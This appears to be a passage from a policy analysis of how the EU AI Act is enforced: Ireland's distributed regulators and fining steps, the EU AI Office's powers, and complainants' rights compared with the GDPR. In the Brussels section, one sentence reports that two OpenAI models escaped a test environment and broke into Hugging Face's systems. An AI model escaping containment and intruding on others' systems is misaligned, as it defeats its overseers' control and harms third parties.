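Ireland's president signed the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act on 21 July 2026, about a month after the government published the bill. Parliament made no amendments, according to *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026), an article by the Irish law firm Matheson. The parliamentary committee that held hearings on an earlier outline of the bill had not published its report when the debate was due to begin.

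Ireland has 15 AI Act authorities, including the Central Bank, the Workplace Relations Commission and the Data Protection Commission. The new AI Office of Ireland coordinates them, helps them obtain technical and legal expertise, and promotes AI innovation. The government says it chose this distributed model to draw on existing regulators' experience (Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026*, 2026).

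Sharing experts could answer Poland's objection that each regulator would need its own specialists. Lynch and Davis suggest that Ireland may also intend to meet Article 70 this way. But the Article requires authorities to have qualified staff permanently available, and shared experts may not be enough if several authorities need them at once.

Ireland also shows why the number of countries that have named authorities is a poor measure of readiness. It designated its first nine market surveillance authorities days before the August 2025 deadline, but its law on AI Act fines took effect almost a year later.

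IHREC objected to the government's plans in May 2026 in *Commission raises concerns over independence, coherence and transparency in proposed AI legislation* (2026). It said the AI Office of Ireland would be under ministerial control, contrary to the EU law's requirement of independence, and criticised inadequate resources and weak transparency.

The law as passed partly supports the objection about independence. The Minister for Enterprise can order the office to follow government policy on AI, but must lay each order before parliament. These orders cannot cover fines, the coordination of regulators or their access to expertise. The minister has more influence over the office's size and leadership. Two ministers must approve its staffing, and the Minister for Enterprise chose the first board, which includes an official from the minister's department, according to Irish Legal News' *Mary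 Doyle takes the helm at AI Office of Ireland*. The minister is also one of the 15 authorities the office coordinates.

The 15 authorities investigate companies and the office mainly supports them, so these powers matter less for individual cases than IHREC's criticism might suggest. But the powers could still be used to keep the office too small to give much support.

IHREC and ICCL had asked for a register of AI systems that public bodies use. The law creates a much narrower register, covering banned practices, serious incidents and systems in critical infrastructure. Freedom of information rules cover only records about the office's general administration, so outsiders may find the office harder to study than Ryan and Toner found the GDPR regulators.

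The Irish government allocated €1.4 million in its 2026 budget to establish the office, according to eolas Magazine's *Technology and innovation report*. This is about a twentieth of the DPC's 2025 budget, although it pays for a new coordinating body and not for the 15 authorities' own work. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Budget 2026* (2025) describes the office's purpose as driving AI adoption and "proportionate regulation". The 2027 budget includes money for the office to promote AI literacy, according to Kitson's *Digital Business Ireland welcomes budget measures to support AI adoption* (2026). Neither aim is the same as paying for investigations. The department gave no staff number when it launched the office, so it is hard to judge whether €1.4 million is enough.

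### How an Irish fine takes effect

Suppose an Irish authority suspects that a company has broken the AI Act. For most of the 15 authorities, the law sets out the following steps:

1. An officer of the authority sends the company a notice of suspected non-compliance, and the company can respond.
2. If the officer still suspects a breach and the authority agrees, the officer refers the case to the AI Office of Ireland, which assigns an independent adjudicator.
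3. The adjudicator considers the evidence, decides whether the company broke the law and sets any fine. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, whichever is higher, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. Small companies and public bodies have lower limits.
4. The authority has 14 working days to adopt the finding. It can decline if it is not satisfied that a breach occurred, which ends the case.
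5. The company has 28 working days to appeal to the High Court. If it does not appeal, the authority must ask the court to confirm the finding. The fine takes effect only with the court's confirmation.

The Central Bank and the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission have separate procedures. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) brought the law into force on 31 July but left out two entries in the list of authorities that can use the steps above. In the bill, those entries are the media regulator and the DPC, so the DPC could not use those steps when the law took effect.

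An independent adjudicator protects companies from a regulator that acts as both investigator and judge, but it cannot make a reluctant regulator pursue a case. The regulator can refuse to refer the case to the adjudicator or decline to adopt the adjudicator's finding.

Like the DPC's GDPR fines, these fines need court confirmation, which could delay payment, but the new law is meant to limit the delay. If the company does not appeal, the court must confirm the fine unless it finds a fundamental legal error or considers the fine clearly excessive. After an appeal, the company can go to a higher court only with the High Court's permission, and only on a point of law of exceptional public importance. A large company could still contest a fine in the High Court, and the adjudicator must wait if a disputed point of law goes to that court first.

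If a company breaks one of the Act's bans, or its system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, an authority's officer can issue a prohibition notice that takes effect immediately, without waiting for a fine. The company can appeal to the District Court, but the notice stays in force unless the court suspends it. ICCL prefers orders to fines, so this may be the most useful part of the law from its point of view. The power still depends on an authority that has enough staff to find the problem and is willing to act.

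### The team in Brussels

The EU AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The unit responsible had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The work is technically demanding. Shortly before the powers took effect, for example, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

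The unit is only part of the EU AI Office, which can draw on staff from the Commission's digital policy department. The office can also call on a panel of up to 60 independent experts, who help national authorities on request. But the July 2026 amendment gave the office many more AI systems to supervise.

These figures do not show that central supervision is better funded. The DPC has about eight times as many staff as the unit in Brussels, but it receives thousands of cases a year. The unit supervises far fewer companies, although each investigation may require rarer skills. Ireland's €1.4 million is also a poor comparison because it excludes what the 15 authorities spend on AI.

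Central supervision makes better use of scarce specialists. Poland's argument for a single authority is even stronger across the EU, because one team can examine a widely used model once instead of 27 countries each hiring people to do it. But a shortage of specialists in Brussels would do more damage than one in Dublin, because no national authority can step in when the EU AI Office alone supervises a system.

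## Can a person harmed by an AI system get a regulator to act?

Anyone can complain to a regulator about a breach of the AI Act, but the Act does not require the regulator to rule on the complaint or report back. The GDPR gives complainants stronger rights on paper.

### How the right to complain entered the Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 gave affected people no right to complain. It followed product safety law, which mainly sets duties for companies and powers for the authorities that check them. That October, BEUC asked for consumer rights to complain and seek redress, including through collective lawsuits. In November, EDRi, Access Now and more than 100 other organisations called in a joint statement for individuals and groups to have a right to an explanation and a remedy. They also wanted public interest organisations to be able to trigger an investigation by filing a complaint.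 ICCL made a similar request for complainants in its letter of February 2022.

In December 2022, national governments proposed that the AI Act let people complain to a market surveillance authority, which would handle the complaint under its own procedures. The European Parliament went further in June 2023. Its text required authorities to tell complainants about the progress and outcome of their case, and let complainants go to court if an authority ignored them for three months.

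The final Act of 2024 includes the governments' version of the right to complain, as well as the right to an explanation and the link to collective consumer lawsuits that Parliament proposed. It omits Parliament's proposed duty for regulators to report back to complainants and its proposed right to a remedy in court.

### What a rejected job applicant could do

Suppose a Spanish employer uses the hiring tool that ranks women lower after parental leave, and rejects an applicant because of her ranking. Article 85 lets her complain to the Spanish market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its work, according to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* shows that the 2026 amendment did not change that wording.

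Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person affected by an employer's decision ask the employer to explain what part the AI system played in it and what the decision's main elements were. The article covers decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and rely on a listed high-risk system, other than systems for critical infrastructure. The GDPR already entitles people to information about the logic of fully automated decisions, so Article 86 adds most where a human decides with the help of AI.

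A job applicant whom an employer rejects using an AI hiring tool probably can't use Article 86 to get an explanation before 2 December 2027, when the rules that classify such tools as high-risk start to apply. The exemption for systems already on the market could exclude her for longer. The adopted amendment, as published by the Council of the EU, exempts all "operators", which include employers that use such a tool. On that wording, if a tool goes on sale in November 2027 and never changes, the applicants rejected using it might never have a right to an explanation under the AI Act.

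An equality body could help a person harmed by an AI system. Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain AI Act documents and ask a market surveillance authority to organise a technical test if the documents don't show whether a high-risk system breaks the law. Civil society groups dislike the amended procedure because requests for documents must go through that authority. But the amendment also widened access from documentation on listed high-risk systems to any information or documentation produced under the Act.

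The remaining route is a lawsuit, which does not require a regulator to act. An EU directive on representative actions lets approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers to stop an unlawful practice or obtain compensation. Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to the laws the directive covers, and the amendment brought this change into force in late July 2026. The directive probably would not help a job applicant, who is not acting as a consumer, but once the high-risk rules apply it could help people whose bank refuses them a loan because of a faulty credit-scoring system.

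### How this compares with the GDPR

Articles 77 to 80 of the GDPR set out the rights of complainants and the organisations that help them.

| | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | A person whose data the case concerns | Any person or organisation |
| What the authority must do | Investigate as far as appropriate and report the progress and outcome | Take the complaint into account, under its own procedures |
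| If the authority does nothing | The complainant can go to court after three months without news | The Act offers no remedy, though national law may |
| Suing the company | The person can sue for a breach of the GDPR | The Act gives individuals no such right, but consumer organisations can bring collective actions |
| Help from an organisation | It can act with the person's mandate, or without one where national law allows | It can complain in its own name |

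The AI Act allows a wider range of complainants than the GDPR. *EU AI Act Decoded*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that both people and organisations can complain, although it describes the Act's rights as limited compared with the GDPR's. ICCL therefore doesn't need to find an affected person before it files a complaint.

The GDPR gives people stronger rights once they have filed a complaint. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that national courts must be able to fully review an authority's decision on a complaint. But the same court held in September 2024 that an authority need not fine a company or order changes every time it finds a breach, so a complainant can't insist on a penalty.

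Civil society was concerned early on about the lack of a reply to complainants. In *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*, Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024) urged groups to demand that authorities give complainants feedback. Authorities could do this without any change to the Act, because Article 85 leaves the procedure to them. The report, which the European AI & Society Fund commissioned from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, also recommended looking for test cases that combine the AI Act with equality law and the GDPR.

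People with a grievance about a general-purpose model have fewer ways to complain. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* describes the EU AI Office's online form, which excludes complaints about the main duties of model developers. A separate channel takes those complaints, but only from companies that build AI systems on the model. A start-up can therefore complain that its supplier has no proper copyright policy, but a novelist whose books the supplier may have used for training cannot use either channel.

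### ICCL's complaint about TikTok

ICCL had a complaint in mind before anyone had the right to make one under the AI Act. In *Ireland Should Urgently Designate Regulators To Enforce EU AI Act Prohibitions*, Shrishak (2025) wrote to Ireland's enterprise minister on 3 July 2025 about TikTok's recommender system, which selects the videos each user sees. Citing material from a lawsuit by 14 US state attorneys general, ICCL argued that the system harms children in ways that Article 5 of the Act prohibits. That article bans manipulative techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age where they distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The lawsuit contains allegations, so a regulator would still have had to establish that the system distorted behaviour and caused significant harm.

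Penalties for breaking the bans were due to take effect on 2 August 2025. Shrishak said ICCL could not complain on that date unless Ireland specified which authority would receive the complaint. The government had published a list of authorities in March without saying which would enforce the bans.

Even if Ireland had named an authority, ICCL would have had no right under the Act to complain a year earlier, because Article 85 began to apply only on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The Commission noted in a 2026 review of the bans that they were in force but the enforcement rules were not, according to a Portuguese government summary, *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*. An Irish authority could still have accepted ICCL's material informally and prepared a case.

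Under the original Act, the complaint would have been the responsibility of a national authority, though not necessarily Ireland's. TikTok operates across the EU, so an authority in any member state could have examined the system in its own country.

Under the amended Article 75, the complaint would go to the EU AI Office in Brussels, which alone supervises AI in very large platforms. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* lists TikTok among them. ICCL would fill in an online form with its name and contact details, the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description of the breach, and would receive a reference number. The office would tell ICCL if the complaint fell outside its remit, and might pass it to another authority with ICCL's consent. The European Commission does not promise to report the outcome.

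The law doesn't require the office to act on a complaint. Under the amendment, the office "may" use its powers after a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation, but it has no deadline for deciding whether to use them. It must give a reasoned answer within four months only when a national authority asks it to act. ICCL's best tactic might therefore be to persuade an authority in Ireland or elsewhere to make the request. That authority would need well-founded reasons to suspect a breach, and ICCL would have no right to see the answer.

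The office may also begin with TikTok's own risk assessments and audits. The amendment's preamble describes these documents, which platforms produce under the Digital Services Act, as the "first point of entry" for assessing their AI. Under the preamble, officials can use information from a case under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so TikTok could refuse to let the EU AI Office use evidence the Commission already held from a Digital Services Act investigation.

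A complainant whom the office ignores can turn to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration by EU institutions but cannot give them binding orders. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, took a dispute over the AI Act to the Ombudsman in October 2025, arguing that the Commission's code of practice let model developers avoid a duty to disclose energy use (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*). In response, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make its guidance clearer (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

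EU competition law gives complainants stronger rights than the AI Act does. If the Commission rejects a formal complaint from someone with a legitimate interest, it must give reasons and issue a decision that the complainant can challenge in court. The Commission could handle complaints the same way under the AI Act, but legislators did not require it to.

### No authority to complain to

After the right to complain took effect, Denmark had the same problem that ICCL described in Ireland. Rules on labelling deepfakes and identifying chatbots took effect on 2 August 2026, but the government had not decided which authorities would supervise them, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). A bill on supervision had lapsed because of the March election, and the ministry expected to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year.

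Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that a citizen who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. The business lobby Dansk Industri also objected that companies had to obey rules that no authority could advise them on. A Dane could still complain to the EU AI Office about Meta's assistant in Facebook, but not about a deepfake that a Danish company had published without a label.

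No authority appears to have announced a decision on an Article 85 complaint by early December 2026. The right was only four months old, and most of the high-risk rules that people might complain about did not yet apply. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU AI Office had started work on its own initiative, sending its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August.

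### Draft rules for cases in Brussels

On 12 October 2026 the Commission published draft rules for the EU AI Office's cases against companies whose AI systems it supervises. The rules cover how a company sees the evidence against it, how the Commission protects business secrets, and how long the Commission has to impose and collect fines (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Companies would see the file only through outside advisers. None of these rules would give complainants a hearing or a decision.

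The Commission had little power to add such rights. The amended Act authorises it to regulate access to the file, the disclosure of information and time limits, but does not mention a complainant's role in the case. Parliament and national governments would have to change the Act to add them.

The time limits could still help people who complain. The office has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and under the draft any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to ten years in total. In the Google location case, the DPC imposed its fine more than six years after the infringements ended, which a strict five-year limit would have prevented.

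People who give the office information face another difficulty, because the company under investigation can later see much of the file, though not confidential information. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, responded to the draft rules in 2026. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* broadly supports them but asks for stronger protection for these third parties and for equal treatment on time limits. The request for protection is practical, because a former employee or small business customer who knows a system best may also have the most to fear from its maker. The office runs an anonymous channel, but only for people with a professional connection to the company.

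### The missing advisory forum

Civil society groups also expected a formal voice in how the Commission applies the Act. The Act provides for an advisory forum in which companies, researchers and civil society advise the Commission and national governments. Applications to join closed in September 2025. Seven months later, the Commission had not announced the members or a first meeting.

In April 2026, 30 organisations, including Access Now, BEUC and EDRi, protested in a letter to the head of the EU AI Office (Statewatch, *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, 2026). They said the office had not properly answered several requests for a timetable. They argued that without the forum, influence depended on contacts and closeness to Brussels, which the communities most at risk from AI often lack. They also thought the forum could have advised on changes to the Act. Negotiators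 agreed the main points of the amendment on 7 May.

The forum could not have opened investigations or decided complaints. Its absence matters more for the guidance that determines what counts as a breach, because the office was discussing the bans and high-risk categories mainly with national governments.

### Would a stronger right produce more decisions?

There is a reasonable case for giving complainants a weaker right under the AI Act than under the GDPR. Market surveillance exists to find dangerous products, and complaints are one source of information about them. If authorities had to decide every complaint, the people who complained most would set their priorities. This problem would be worse under the AI Act than under the GDPR, because the AI Act lets anyone complain, including a competitor. Ireland's Data Protection Commission already attributes some of its extra work to people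 using AI tools to write complaints.

Legislators also assumed that people had other remedies. *Recital 170* of the AI Act states that EU and national law already provide effective ones. The rejected applicant could sue the employer for discrimination, but she would need to know that the tool had disadvantaged her, and Article 86 may not yet help her find out. In 2025 the Commission also abandoned a proposed directive that would have made some claims for damage caused by AI easier to prove.

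The GDPR's record weakens the groups' argument that complainants need stronger rights. People who complain under the GDPR have nearly all the rights that Parliament wanted for complainants under the AI Act, yet noyb found that almost none of the complaints to the DPC ended in a formal decision. Going to court is also slow and uncertain, as Ryan found when he challenged the DPC over online advertising auctions.

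Still, a court remedy has sometimes made a large difference. In 2013 the Irish regulator refused to investigate Max Schrems's complaint about Facebook's data transfers to the United States. He challenged the refusal in court, and the case led the Court of Justice to strike down the EU–US data transfer arrangement in 2015. The case predates the GDPR, but it shows what a complainant can achieve when a court can review a regulator's refusal. Under the AI Act, a regulator can leave the complaint unanswered.

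Complaints can also put pressure on a regulator even if they don't lead to a ruling. According to Digital Watch's *NOYB files complaint against X over AI data use*, noyb filed complaints in nine countries to push the DPC to act on X's use of personal data to train AI. The DPC was already seeking to restrict that use, so it is hard to tell how much difference the complaints made. For AI in large platforms, this tactic loses most of its value under the AI Act, because all nine complaints would end up with the EU AI Office.

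Requiring regulators to give complainants reasons would create less work than requiring them to decide every case. The EU AI Office must already give national authorities a reasoned reply, and legislators could extend that duty to complainants, perhaps with an exception for repetitive or trivial complaints. A regulator reluctant to act would then have to explain why. But even brief replies would take time away from investigations at an office short of specialists.
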